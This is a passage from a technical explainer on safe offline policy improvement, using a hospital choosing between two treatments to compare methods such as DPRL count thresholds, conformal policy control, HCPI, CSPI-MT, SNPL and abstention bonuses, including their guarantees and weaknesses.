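Unlike in the pre-trial study, the bounds in this study come from point estimates without a confidence band, so a small positive gain may still be sampling error. The guarantee also holds only if the limits, which came from the same data, are correct and students don't change their behaviour when a cut-off moves, for example by studying less once a loan is easier to get.

### Hidden reasons behind past decisions

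One advantage of a fixed rule for the analyst is that it uses only recorded facts, so nothing unrecorded can have influenced who got which treatment. When doctors decide for themselves, the records contain both treatments, but the patients who got each one may differ in ways nobody wrote down. These differences are called *hidden confounding* if they also affect the outcome.

Suppose the hospital had a hundred times as many patients in state D, with the same success rates, and the doctors could see which cases were severe but did not record it.

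| State D | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Milder cases | 40,500 of 54,000 (0.75) | 1,360 of 1,600 (0.85) |
| Severe cases | 1,500 of 6,000 (0.25) | 840 of 2,400 (0.35) |
| All cases, as recorded | 42,000 of 60,000 (0.70) | 2,200 of 4,000 (0.55) |

Treatment 2 is better by 0.10 for both kinds of patient, but it looks worse by 0.15 in the records because 60% of the patients who got it were severe cases, against 10% of those on treatment 1. DPRL would prescribe treatment 1 for everyone. The stricter rule, which requires a lower confidence bound above zero, would do the same because the lower bound on treatment 1's estimated advantage is now about +0.008. The success rate in D would actually fall from 0.691 to 0.684. With this many patients, the sampling error is tiny, so the confidence interval is narrow but excludes the true value.

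Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), limit how strongly hidden facts may have influenced the choice of treatment. Their limit comes from the *marginal sensitivity model*, which requires

1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment 2 given the state and the hidden facts) / (odds given the state alone) ≤ Λ

Setting Λ = 1 allows no hidden influence, and larger values allow more. This limit gives each patient a range of possible inverse-probability weights. The learner then looks for the policy that minimizes worst-case regret, the largest loss that switching from the current policy could cause across those ranges. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) states a closely related objective as maximizing the worst-case gain.

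In state A, a switch to treatment 2 affects the 800 patients now on treatment 1. Treatment 2 failed in 28% of the patients who got it, and under the limit its failure rate in the other 800 can be at most Λ times as high. Those 800 now succeed 60% of the time, so the switch is sure to help only if 1 − 0.28Λ is above 0.60, which means Λ below 1.43. The same calculation for the other states, with the original table's averages taken as exact, gives the following. (In C, the tighter limit is that the success rate can be at most Λ times lower.)

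| State | Change | Patients who received the adopted treatment | Change is sure to help if Λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone to treatment 2 | 200 | 1.43 |
| B | Everyone to treatment 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| C | Everyone to treatment 2 | 30 | 1.25 |
| D | Everyone to treatment 1 | 600 | 1.5 |

If the averages in state B were right, the change there could withstand more hidden confounding than any other, but there are far too few patients to rely on those averages. State A has plenty of patients, but a small amount of hidden confounding would undermine the case for switching. Doctors there choose treatment 2 for 20% of patients. If that chance varied between 15% and 26% depending on some unrecorded fact, the records could no longer show that the switch helps.

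In the example with severe cases, severity changes the odds by a factor of up to 6. A hospital that set Λ = 6 would keep its current practice and avoid the harmful change, but it would also miss the best policy, treatment 2 for everyone, which would succeed 78% of the time. The hospital cannot learn the right value of Λ from its records, but it can work out the value at which its decision would change and ask its doctors whether an unrecorded fact could matter that much. Kallus and Zhou call bounds that allow unlimited hidden confounding highly conservative, and at this hospital such bounds would rule out every change.

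Hidden facts also make deferring to the doctors different from copying their probabilities. When SPIBB keeps treatment 2 at 6.3% in D, a program following its policy gives the treatment to a random 6.3% of patients. If treatment 2 helped only severe cases and the doctors picked those out, choosing at random would lose most of the benefit. A learner that returns DEFER leaves the choice of patients to the doctors.

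### Harm to individual patients

Even if the hospital knew every success rate exactly, it would not know how many patients a change would harm. In state A, treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 2 fails 28% of the time. If treatment 1 would also have failed all the patients whom treatment 2 fails, switching to treatment 2 harms nobody. If treatment 1 would have cured all of them, switching harms 28% of patients and helps another 40%. The hospital cannot find out which case is true by collecting more data, because no patient gets both treatments under the same conditions.

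Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the *harm rate* of an action as the share of patients who do worse under it than they would have under a reference action, which can come from the current policy. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms them in a quarter of the decisions. Their method subtracts the estimated harm rate, multiplied by a weight β, from each outcome and then trains an ordinary learner on the results.

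To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume that there is no hidden confounding and choose a value for the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. By their formula for normally distributed outcomes, if the standard deviation is 2 under each action, a treatment that is better by 1 on average harms 36% of patients when ρ = 0 and 13% when ρ = 0.9. With β = 4, the learner would reject the treatment in the first case (1 − 4 × 0.36 is negative) and adopt it in the second. Because the data cannot identify ρ, they recommend trying a range of values. If the decision changes within that range, the hospital has a reason to defer, and a count threshold cannot detect it.

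Some statisticians doubt that decisions should depend on such comparisons. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an objection by Gelman and Mikhaeil, who imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. If a life saved by choosing the safer game counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, the rule can recommend the more dangerous game.

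Koch and colleagues answer that giving extra weight to harm can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose 6/7 of arrestees would avoid rearrest with cash bail and 5/6 without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes it for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm done by the state may reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent if they take into account everything that could have happened to a person, not only what did happen. This answers the charge of incoherence but does not solve the measurement problem. They note that the data can identify the expected value only for *additive* utilities, which score each of a person's possible outcomes without regard to the others. A hospital that wants to count harm separately therefore usually needs an assumption like Li and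 colleagues' value for ρ.

### When the worst case recommends nothing

A method that makes only the changes it can justify in the worst case may change nothing, as happened with most of the pre-trial assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias toward the status quo and stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make the current rule desirable. The worst case may also be one that nobody considers likely. Where the bounds themselves are too wide, more records under the same rule would not help. The hospital would need a defensible assumption or new data from patients who receive the untried treatment (a later section covers exploration after deployment).

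Ben-Michael and colleagues mention two other criteria. One is a Bayesian analysis, which gives each possible success rate a prior probability and compares averages, so unlikely extremes count for less. Where the data cannot settle the question, though, the result depends largely on the prior.

*Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. In the fixed-rule example with a limit of 0.40, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time in C, and treatment 2 succeeds between 32% and 100% of the time. Keeping treatment 1 could forgo 0.60, while switching could lose at most 0.08, so minimax regret favors switching. That seems reasonable, but the criterion doesn't guarantee doing at least as well as now. Without any limit, keeping treatment 1 could still forgo 0.60 and switching could lose 0.40, so minimax regret would favor switching everyone in C to a treatment about which the hospital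 knows nothing.

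## Setting the threshold: safety against the number of changes

A lower count threshold N∧ lets DPRL make more changes, but each change may be based on fewer patients. The table below shows DPRL applied to the hospital's records at five thresholds, with δ = 0.05. The loss cap is the largest drop in the success rate that Theorem 1 allows.

| N∧ | States that change | Patients who would get a different treatment | Estimated gain | Loss cap |
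|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 1,160 of 2,000 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| 30 | A, C, D | 870 | 0.0525 | 0.41 |
| 50 | A, D | 840 | 0.051 | 0.30 |
| 200 | A, D | 840 | 0.051 | 0.15 |
| 250 | D | 40 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

The estimated gain is highest at N∧ = 10, but nearly half of it comes from state B, where only ten patients received treatment 2. A threshold of 30 removes that change, and any higher threshold also removes the change in C, which added only 0.0015. The policy then stays the same up to a threshold of 200.

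Raising N∧ above 200 removes the change in state A, where exactly 200 patients received treatment 2. This is the best-supported change in the table, with a gap of more than three standard errors between the treatments, and removing it loses 94% of the remaining gain. The change in D remains until N∧ passes 600, although the gap there is only about 1.9 standard errors. The stronger change is removed first because the threshold does not depend on the size of the gap or the number of patients on the other treatment.

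The loss cap is also a poor guide to how safe a particular policy is. DPRL returns the same policy at thresholds of 31 and 200, yet the cap falls from 0.39 to 0.15, because the proof counts only N∧ observations of each adopted action. A hospital could quote the lower cap for that policy if it corrected for comparing several thresholds on the same data. Applying the union bound to all eight state-treatment pairs makes the caps hold at every threshold at once, and raises the cap at 200 only from 0.15 to 0.16.

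The share of patients whose treatment changes is a second limit on how far the success rate can fall. At N∧ = 250 this limit is 2%, compared with 13% from Theorem 1. At N∧ = 10 it is 58%, compared with 71%. Theorem 1 gives the tighter limit only at the three thresholds in between.

The hospital could also choose the loss it will tolerate and use the theorem to calculate the threshold N∧. For a loss of two percentage points, it would need about 7,500 patients who received the same treatment in the same state, even if only one state-treatment pair had to meet the threshold. The largest such group has 800 patients, so DPRL would defer in every state. In practice, researchers have chosen the threshold by experiment.

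### The grid experiment

Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with 100 states and four actions. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the top-right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes a random move. The current policy is a "careless expert" that acts optimally except in a few states, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time.

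They sampled 500 datasets of 10 to 500 trajectories each and tried thresholds of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30. They judged each method by its mean value over the runs and by its CVaR 5%, the average of the worst 5% of runs (25 of the 500).

As N∧ rose, DPRL's mean value fell and its CVaR improved. Compared with SPIBB, PQI and CQL, it had a similar mean value and did better in the worst runs. (The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers.) Sharma and colleagues also found that at higher thresholds, DPRL could choose the optimal action in fewer of the grid's states. But in states where it could still choose between several actions, it picked a better one more often, because it had more data on each.

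They found that a threshold of 20 worked well for DPRL, SPIBB and PQI. That is hard to reach in the states where the expert is careless, because the expert takes the other three actions in only 10% of its visits. Even if it always took the best action then, 20 observations of it would require about 200 visits on average. A bad move may send the agent back to the same state, so one trajectory can supply several of these visits, but then the observations are not independent.

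Theorem 1 cannot justify the choice of 20, because at δ = 0.05 its cap exceeds the largest possible loss for any discount factor above 0.61. The evidence for 20 is that it worked in the simulator.

SPIBB also relies on knowing the current policy. On the grid, its CVaR got worse when Sharma and colleagues made it estimate the expert's policy from the data, and DPRL did better in the worst runs. Using an estimated policy had also hurt SPIBB in the helicopter test by Simão and colleagues.

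### Five Atari games

Sharma and colleagues also trained each method on 100,000 samples from each of five Atari games (Amidar, Bowling, Freeway, Pong and Q*bert) and then let it play 20 episodes. DPRL learned good policies in all five.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the training data. According to the main text, a careless expert took the worst action half the time, but according to the appendix, each action came with equal probability from one of two neural networks, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 1 million. The appendix is probably right, because it specifies how both networks were trained and how their actions were mixed.

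The appendix describes the less trained network as "less performant but reasonable", and such a network will often choose a good action. DPRL therefore had much better examples to learn from than the main text suggests, which makes the result less impressive.

The best threshold for DPRL was 5 in every game. For SPIBB it was 5 in Amidar, 10 in Bowling and Pong, and 30 in Freeway and Q*bert. Since 5 was the lowest value that Sharma and colleagues tried, DPRL might have scored higher with less protection. A threshold of 5 is also too low for the guarantee to matter, because at δ = 0.05 the printed cap for continuous states exceeds the largest possible loss for any discount factor above 0.45.

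### The radius in continuous states

In continuous states, DPRL-C counts neighbours within a radius r, so the threshold and the radius are hard to set separately.

Suppose the hospital sorts its patients by a single measurement and has 20 patients on treatment 2 per unit of that measurement. To find 50 such patients around a new one, the program must search a range 2.5 units wide, so r = 1.25. With N∧ = 200, it needs r = 5. If the hospital keeps r at 1.25, it will defer for everyone.

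Widening the radius to include more neighbours can also weaken the guarantee beyond some point. In Theorem 2, the bound for continuous states, quadrupling N∧ halves the part of the cap that covers sampling error. But if the treatment's success rate changes steadily along the measurement, quadrupling r also quadruples the other part, ε_r.

When each state is described by many measurements, the radius r matters far more than the threshold N∧. Sharma and colleagues described each Atari state by 16 numbers. If states were spread evenly over 16 dimensions, a 10% larger radius would contain 4.6 times as many neighbours. Real data are more clustered, so the effect is usually smaller, but a modest change in r can still matter more than the choice between N∧ = 10 and N∧ = 30.

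The Atari appendix is inconsistent about the radius. The text gives 0.001 for all methods, but the table of best settings lists 0.0001 for DPRL and 0.001 for SPIBB and PQI. If the table is right, DPRL required much closer matches than SPIBB and PQI did, which may explain why a threshold of only 5 worked best for it.

The number r also has no meaning without the distance formula. In the blood-pressure study, Sharma and colleagues used r = 10 and gave a weight of 15 to several yes-or-no features, such as whether the last action was a certain dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. They call the measure a weighted Euclidean distance, which could mean that the weight multiplies either the difference or the squared difference. Two patients who differ only in one of these features are 15 apart in the first case, so they are never neighbours, but about 3.9 apart in the second, so they always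 are neighbours.

### Why a hospital cannot tune the threshold this way

In a video game, a researcher can test a threshold by letting the resulting policy play and recording its score. On the grid, Sharma and colleagues could also draw hundreds of new datasets to see how badly the worst policies performed. A hospital has one set of records and could score a policy directly only by treating patients with it. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* calls such online exploration unsafe and infeasible, so only past records are available for training and evaluation.

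The gain estimated from the training data cannot replace the score. In the hospital example, lowering the threshold can only add changes with a non-negative estimated advantage, so the estimated gain never falls. A hospital that chose the threshold with the highest estimated gain would always choose the lowest one it tried.

A simulator built from the hospital's own records would have the same weakness. In that simulator, treatment 2 would succeed 80% of the time in state B, because eight of the ten patients recovered. The change in B would look safe in nearly every simulated run, whatever the treatment's true success rate.

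For the blood-pressure study, Sharma and colleagues compared thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 and had to judge the policies by estimates from logged data, which they expected to be imperfect in parts of the state space. (The next section covers such estimates, along with the bonus for abstaining that Sawarni and colleagues use in place of a count.)

### Stating a tolerated risk instead

A count of 50 also means little to the people responsible for a hospital's results. They are more likely to know what failure rate they would accept. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a method, CPC, that starts from such a rate. They point out that the usual settings for caution, such as a penalty weight, do not correspond to any particular failure rate, so users have to try many values and measure the risk of each. CPC sets the level of caution using only data from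 the current policy.

CPC needs a *loss* for each outcome, a number between 0 and some maximum B. In the hospital, a failed treatment has a loss of 1 and a successful one a loss of 0. The *risk* of a policy is its expected loss, here its failure rate, and the user chooses the highest tolerable risk α. CPC then blends the current policy π_b with a new policy π_new, which may come from any learner. The blend gives each action a probability proportional to

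min( π_new(a|s), β · π_b(a|s) )

where β caps the ratio of new to old probabilities. A very small β returns the current policy, and a very large one returns the new policy unchanged.

To choose β, the program

1. takes logged outcomes that it did not use to train the new policy;
2. prepares a list of possible caps, guided by the ratios of new to old probabilities in the data;
3. starts with the smallest cap and weights each logged outcome by how much more or less likely the blend is to take that action than the policy that generated the data;
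4. adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss and the largest weight that any action could have;
5. calculates the weighted average loss and moves on to the next cap if this is at most α;
6. stops at the first cap that fails and returns the one before it, or the current policy if no cap passes.

Suppose a new policy gives treatment 2 to 90% of patients in state D, where that treatment has the poorer record. The hospital has outcomes for another 640 patients in state D, with the same results as in the original table. The current failure rate is 30.9%, and the hospital will tolerate 35%.

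| Cap β | Patients on treatment 2 | Estimated failure rate, with the imaginary case | At most 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 6% | 31.1% | Yes |
| 0.50 | 24% | 34.0% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 30% | 35.0% | Yes |
| 1.00 | 38% | 36.4% | No |
| 14.4 | 90% | 44.7% | No |

At β = 0.68, each of the 40 patients on treatment 2 counts as 4.8 patients and each of the 600 on treatment 1 as 0.75. The weighted failures come to 220.6 out of 640. The imaginary case adds 4.8 to both numbers, raising the estimate to just under 35%. CPC therefore stops at a cap of about 0.68 and gives treatment 2 to 30% of patients.

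The cap applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so anyone who reads β as a literal limit will underestimate the change. Although β is only 0.68, treatment 2 is 4.8 times as likely under this blend as under current practice.

The search starts with the safest cap and stops at the first failure, so every cap smaller than the chosen one has also passed. With many caps to choose from, a risky one may pass by luck, and a search for the largest passing cap would tend to select it, the same bias as choosing the treatment with the highest estimate. An earlier method, *conformal risk control*, could search in the other direction because it assumed that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. That assumption may not hold for a blend of two policies.

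With two treatments, the program can calculate the blend directly. When there are too many possible actions to list, it can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, β·π_b/π_new), repeating until it accepts one. At β = 0.68, this takes about seven draws per patient. Drawing from the current policy instead, with a matching acceptance rule, takes about five.

### What the guarantee covers

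Under the assumptions below, Prinster and colleagues prove that the blend's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms and on average, when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.35, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.38. In state D, one more failure among the 600 patients on treatment 1 would lower the cap from 0.68 to 0.66. One more among the 40 on treatment 2 would lower it to 0.56. The method is thus less stable, and its guarantee weaker, when an action has few observations.

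The limit applies to an average over both patients and datasets. If nine datasets in ten led to a failure rate of 30% and the tenth led to 80%, the average would be 35%. Theorem 1 for DPRL is stricter in this respect, because it limits the loss in at least 95% of datasets when δ = 0.05. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about whether a particular action is safe for a particular case.

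The proof assumes that the current policy's true risk is at most α. A hospital can set α high enough to meet this assumption, but if the current policy is poor, the standard will be loose. The proof also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that every policy gives some probability to any action the others might take. A rule such as "always treatment 2" would therefore need a small share of current practice mixed in.

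CPC also needs the probabilities of both policies. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating their ratio when the probabilities are unavailable, but note that errors in such estimates invalidate the guarantees of related methods. A hospital that wants to use CPC therefore faces the same difficulty as with SPIBB.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of deployment, these are infeasible to compute because they depend on every order in which the data could have arrived. The program instead treats all past data as if they came from one mixture of the earlier policies, and it estimates the largest weight from a sample. It needs neither approximation in a hospital's first round, when there is one current policy and two treatments.

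### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a related method that sets a filter instead of blending policies. Prinster and colleagues used answers to medical questions from an older language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model had split the answers into separate claims. The filter removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. For example, if an answer contains one true and one false claim, removing the true one raises the share from 50% to 100%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

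The second experiment did use CPC, to decide which records a model should learn from next. Its three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues set up the constraint so that records that departed from the main pattern in the data were likely to be off limits. This put the constraint in direct conflict with a learner that looks for unusual records. With α = 0.2, CPC kept violations at the target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the constraint.

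The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and a test function scored them or rejected them as infeasible. Without CPC, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. CPC kept it near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without CPC, probably because it ran fewer tests on infeasible sequences.

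These results show that the method can hold an average risk near a chosen level in quite different tasks. They are weaker evidence for its use in a hospital, because the constraints in the second and third experiments were artificial and the current policies were distributions that a computer could evaluate. A risk limit of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes one test of a sequence, but no hospital would accept it for serious harm to patients.

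### A blend or a list of changes

CPC and DPRL handle small samples very differently. Suppose the hospital gives CPC a policy that uses treatment 2 for 99% of patients in A, B and C and treatment 1 for 99% in D. The hospital has another 2,000 outcomes with the same results as the original table, and it sets α = 0.38, just above the current failure rate of 0.377. CPC accepts the whole policy, with an estimated failure rate of 0.29, and nearly everyone in B switches to treatment 2 based on evidence from ten patients.

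Running CPC on state B alone would not prevent this, because CPC controls the average risk without requiring enough evidence for each change. The imaginary case amounts to adding one failed patient to the ten who received treatment 2. That makes three failures in eleven instead of two in ten, still far below the current failure rate of 49%.

The output is also harder to review. In the earlier example, the blend randomly assigns 30% of patients in D to treatment 2, so two patients with identical records may get different treatments. A doctor can judge whether treatment 2 suits a certain kind of patient, but has little basis for approving 30% over 20%. At N∧ = 50, DPRL gives the doctor two proposals, treatment 2 in A and treatment 1 in D, each with its own patient count and estimated gain.

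Blending has an advantage when the alternative is to reject a policy altogether. Prinster and colleagues contrast CPC with *Seldonian algorithms*, which return a solution only if the data show with high probability that it meets the user's constraints. CPC can take a policy that would fail such a test and move it towards the current one until its average risk is acceptable. Blending is more useful than a set of separate changes for designing molecules, where there are too many possible sequences to list.

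With DPRL, a doctor can also reject any proposed change without weakening the guarantee, because returning a state to current practice adds nothing to the loss. CPC's guarantee applies only to the blend as a whole. If a policy passes because a large improvement in A makes up for a loss in D, and the doctors then reject the change in A, the remaining policy may exceed the tolerated risk, so the hospital has to run the calibration again.

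## Testing the new policy on held-out data, and letting it abstain

Maximization bias tends to make a learner overestimate the policy it has chosen. Patients whose outcomes played no part in the choice give a fairer estimate. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh based a test on this idea and called it High-Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI). The program

1. splits the records at random, with 20% for training and 80% for testing;
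2. chooses one new policy from the training part;
3. estimates that policy's value from the test part and calculates a lower confidence bound;
4. returns the new policy if the bound is above the current policy's value, and otherwise keeps the current policy.

With a valid 95% bound, the hospital would adopt a worse policy on at most one dataset in twenty. Most of the records go to the test because a small test has a wide margin of error and would reject almost every candidate. That leaves a fifth of the data for finding a good candidate. HCPI also uses this fifth to predict which candidates are likely to pass, so that it doesn't waste the test on one that is likely to fail.

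In one simulation in *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024), the treatment was slightly harmful on average, so the current policy of treating nobody was already the best. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated gain from 2,000 records, without a test, led to a worse policy in over 80% of runs. HCPI stayed within the allowed error rate at every level tried, from 1% to 20%.

The original HCPI compares the new policy with a fixed number for the current policy's value. A hospital has to estimate that number, and HCPI does not account for the estimate's standard error, which is about 0.011 with 2,000 patients. Cho and colleagues therefore adapted the test to the gain, which is the new policy's value minus the current policy's. Patients whom both policies would treat the same way then contribute exactly zero to the estimated gain, so they add no noise.

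HCPI is an early example of a Seldonian algorithm, a type that returns "No Solution Found" when a candidate policy fails the test. A better policy may still exist, because the candidate may have failed only because it was a poor choice or there was too little test data. A hospital that gets this result can keep using its current policy, but someone launching a new service has no current policy to fall back on.

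### One weak state can sink a good policy

Suppose the hospital trains on its original table and tests on 2,000 fresh patients. The fresh results match the original ones, except that treatment 2 succeeds for four of the ten patients in state B instead of eight. The table splits the gain of the best-average policy by state.

| State | Change | Contribution to the gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
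| A | Everyone to treatment 2 | +0.048 | 0.0145 |
| B | Everyone to treatment 2 | −0.0145 | 0.0229 |
| C | Everyone to treatment 2 | +0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| D | Everyone to treatment 1 | +0.003 | 0.0016 |
| All four changes | | +0.038 | 0.0272 |
| Only A and D | | +0.051 | 0.0146 |

The one-sided 95% lower bound is the gain minus 1.645 standard errors. For the policy that makes all four changes, the bound is about −0.007, so the hospital rejects it and loses the well-supported change in A. For the policy that defers in B and C, the bound is about 0.027, so the hospital adopts it.

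State B has 15% of the patients but contributes 71% of the variance, because its estimate depends on the ten patients who received treatment 2. If five of them had recovered instead of four, the bound for all four changes would have been +0.007 and the whole policy would have passed. That one extra recovery would have changed the treatment of 1,160 people, including 290 in state B, where the two treatments would have had identical success rates in the test.

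The hospital must decide to defer in B before it looks at the test results. If it dropped the change after seeing the four out of ten, it would be using the test data to choose the policy, and the bound would no longer be valid. DPRL avoids this problem by using patient counts in the training data to decide where to defer. At N∧ = 50, it defers in B and C, which gives the policy in the table's last row.

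The bound also depends on how the hospital calculates it. The figures above use the average outcome of each treatment in each state. HCPI uses *importance weighting*, which multiplies each patient's outcome by a weight, the new policy's probability of the treatment they received divided by the current policy's probability of it. To estimate a gain, the program subtracts one from this weight before multiplying. In state A, each success on treatment 2 then counts as +4 and each success on treatment 1 as −1. The estimated gains stay the same, but the bounds are lower.

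| Calculation | Bound for all four changes | Bound when deferring in B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcomes, normal approximation | −0.007 | +0.027 |
| Importance weights, normal approximation | −0.027 | +0.007 |
| Importance weights, Hoeffding's inequality | −0.78 | −0.086 |

Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any number of patients, but it uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, which is −1 to 4 for the policy that defers and −1 to 29 for the one that changes B. The normal approximation is less strict but needs a large sample, and ten patients on treatment 2 are too few to trust it in B.

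### Several candidates and several outcomes

If the hospital can test only one candidate, a poor choice in training wastes the test. Cho and colleagues developed CSPI-MT to test several. It works with threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off. It first uses the training data to select the cut-off most likely to pass. It then adds cut-offs with higher estimated gains, as long as all the selected cut-offs are predicted to pass. If several pass, it adopts the one with the highest estimated gain on all the data.

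Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The usual *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With two candidates, each gets 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96. CSPI-MT uses a smaller correction when the candidates are similar. At the hospital, for example, one policy defers only in B and another defers in both B and C. Their estimated gains have a correlation of 0.99 because both gains depend mainly on state A, so a multiplier of about 1.70 is enough.

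CSPI-MT also uses a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines importance weights with a model that predicts each person's outcome. The weights apply only to the model's errors, so the estimate is less noisy. CSPI, a simpler version, uses the same kind of estimate but tests only the cut-off with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated probability of passing the test.

Cho and colleagues compared these methods in simulations and on records of 33,797 unemployed people in France. The French data came from an experiment with publicly and privately run job counselling, and the policies used age to decide which kind each person got. At an allowed error of 5%, CSPI and CSPI-MT found improvements more than twice as often as HCPI in two simulated settings, and about 50% more often on the French data. HCPI with Hoeffding's inequality found none, although at least half the candidates were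 better than the current policy.

The simulated results probably overstate how well the new methods perform, because Cho and colleagues gave the methods an outcome model of the correct form. On the French data, the program had to learn a more complex model, and the advantage was smaller.

A policy can also improve one outcome and harm another. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, distinguish a *goal* outcome, which the policy should raise, from *guardrail* outcomes, which it must not harm by more than a set amount. With probability at least 1 − α, every guardrail j must satisfy

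V_j(new policy) ≥ (1 + w_j) · V_j(current policy)

where w_j is zero or negative. A value of −0.1 allows a 10% loss.

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) uses all the data for both choosing and testing. It

1. calculates lower bounds for each candidate on all the guardrails and takes the lowest;
2. adds random noise to that number, and keeps the candidate if the result is above a threshold of zero plus noise, until it has a set maximum number of candidates;
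3. recalculates the bounds for the candidates it kept, at a stricter error level;
4. returns the one with the highest estimated goal outcome among those that pass, or the current policy if none does.

The noise limits how much one person's record can affect which candidates remain. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any selection by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number set in advance. The selection therefore depends so little on the details of the data that a modest correction makes the bounds valid. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the correction lowers an allowed error of 10% to about 8%.

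The main test used data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users should get text messages. It included 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for testing them. The guardrails required that user retention not fall and that messaging costs rise by at most half. SNPL found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives, which either split the data or applied a Bonferroni correction to every candidate. None of the policies it returned violated a guardrail.

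This advantage may not carry over to a hospital. The company had assigned messages at random, so SNPL could use the known probability of each treatment, whereas a hospital has to estimate how likely its doctors are to choose each one. The method also gains most when there are thousands of candidates and very small effects.

Guardrails could still help with state B if the hospital defined one outcome as success among patients in B and required that it fall by no more than 1%. Any candidate that moved everyone in B to treatment 2 would then fail on the fresh data, however large its gain in A. But each additional guardrail makes it harder for a policy to pass, so a hospital could not protect hundreds of small groups this way.

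### A reward for abstaining

Sawarni and colleagues build abstention into training. Their learner can choose either of two treatments or abstain. In the training objective, an abstention counts as the average of the two treatments' success rates, the expected result of a coin toss between them, plus a bonus p. The bonus exists only in the objective, to make abstaining attractive.

If the two success rates differ by τ, choosing the better treatment beats a coin toss by |τ|/2. Abstaining therefore gives a higher expected reward than either treatment whenever |τ| is below 2p, which is ten percentage points when p = 0.05.

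The learner doesn't estimate τ for each patient. It starts from a set of allowed policies, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions, and then

1. splits the data into halves;
2. finds the policy π̂ with the highest estimated value on the first half;
3. collects all policies whose estimated value is close to that of π̂, the *near-optimal set*;
4. makes an abstaining version of each, which follows π̂ where the two agree and abstains where they disagree;
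5. returns the abstaining version with the highest value on the second half, with the bonus included.

Disagreement between two good policies suggests that the data cannot settle which treatment is better for those patients. A policy π counts as near-optimal if

V̂(π̂) − V̂(π) ≤ (c/κ) · (α² + α · √Δ), where α² = (d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here n is the number of patients, d is the *VC dimension* (a measure of how flexible the allowed policies are), and κ is the smallest probability with which patients received either treatment. Δ measures how far the two policies' weighted outcomes differ on the logged patients, and c is a constant that the theory leaves unspecified. The limit is looser for policies that disagree more with π̂, because the difference in value is harder to estimate.

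Suppose the original table is the first half of the hospital's data and the fresh results are the second half. With four states, there are 16 policies and d = 4. Only one in thirty patients in B received treatment 2, so κ = 1/30. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is at least 0.23. The best and worst policies differ by only 0.16 on the first half, which is within the limit, so all 16 are near-optimal and the learner may abstain in any state, with the second half determining where it does.

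| State | Treatment under π̂ | Its success rate in the second half | Coin toss | Learner abstains if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | p is above 0.06 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | p is zero or more |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | p is above 0.05 |
| D | 1 | 0.70 | 0.625 | p is above 0.075 |

A bonus of 0.055 produces the policy that defers in B and C. At 0.07, the learner also abstains in A and changes only D, although the change in A is worth far more. The count threshold had the same flaw for a different reason. Here the flaw arises because the learner compares each treatment with a coin toss rather than with what the hospital's doctors do.

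In state A, the doctors mostly choose the poorer treatment and succeed 62.4% of the time, which is worse than if they chose between the treatments by coin toss. Switching everyone to treatment 2 raises the success rate by 0.096, compared with the learner's figure of 0.06. In D, the doctors already give the better treatment to 94% of patients, so switching the rest adds only 0.009, compared with the learner's 0.075. A bonus measured from the current policy's value would fit the hospital's problem better.

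### Why the bonus speeds up learning

Sawarni and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the value of the best allowed policy that never abstains minus the value of the learned policy. With the bonus counted as part of the learned policy's value, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most a constant times

(d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²)

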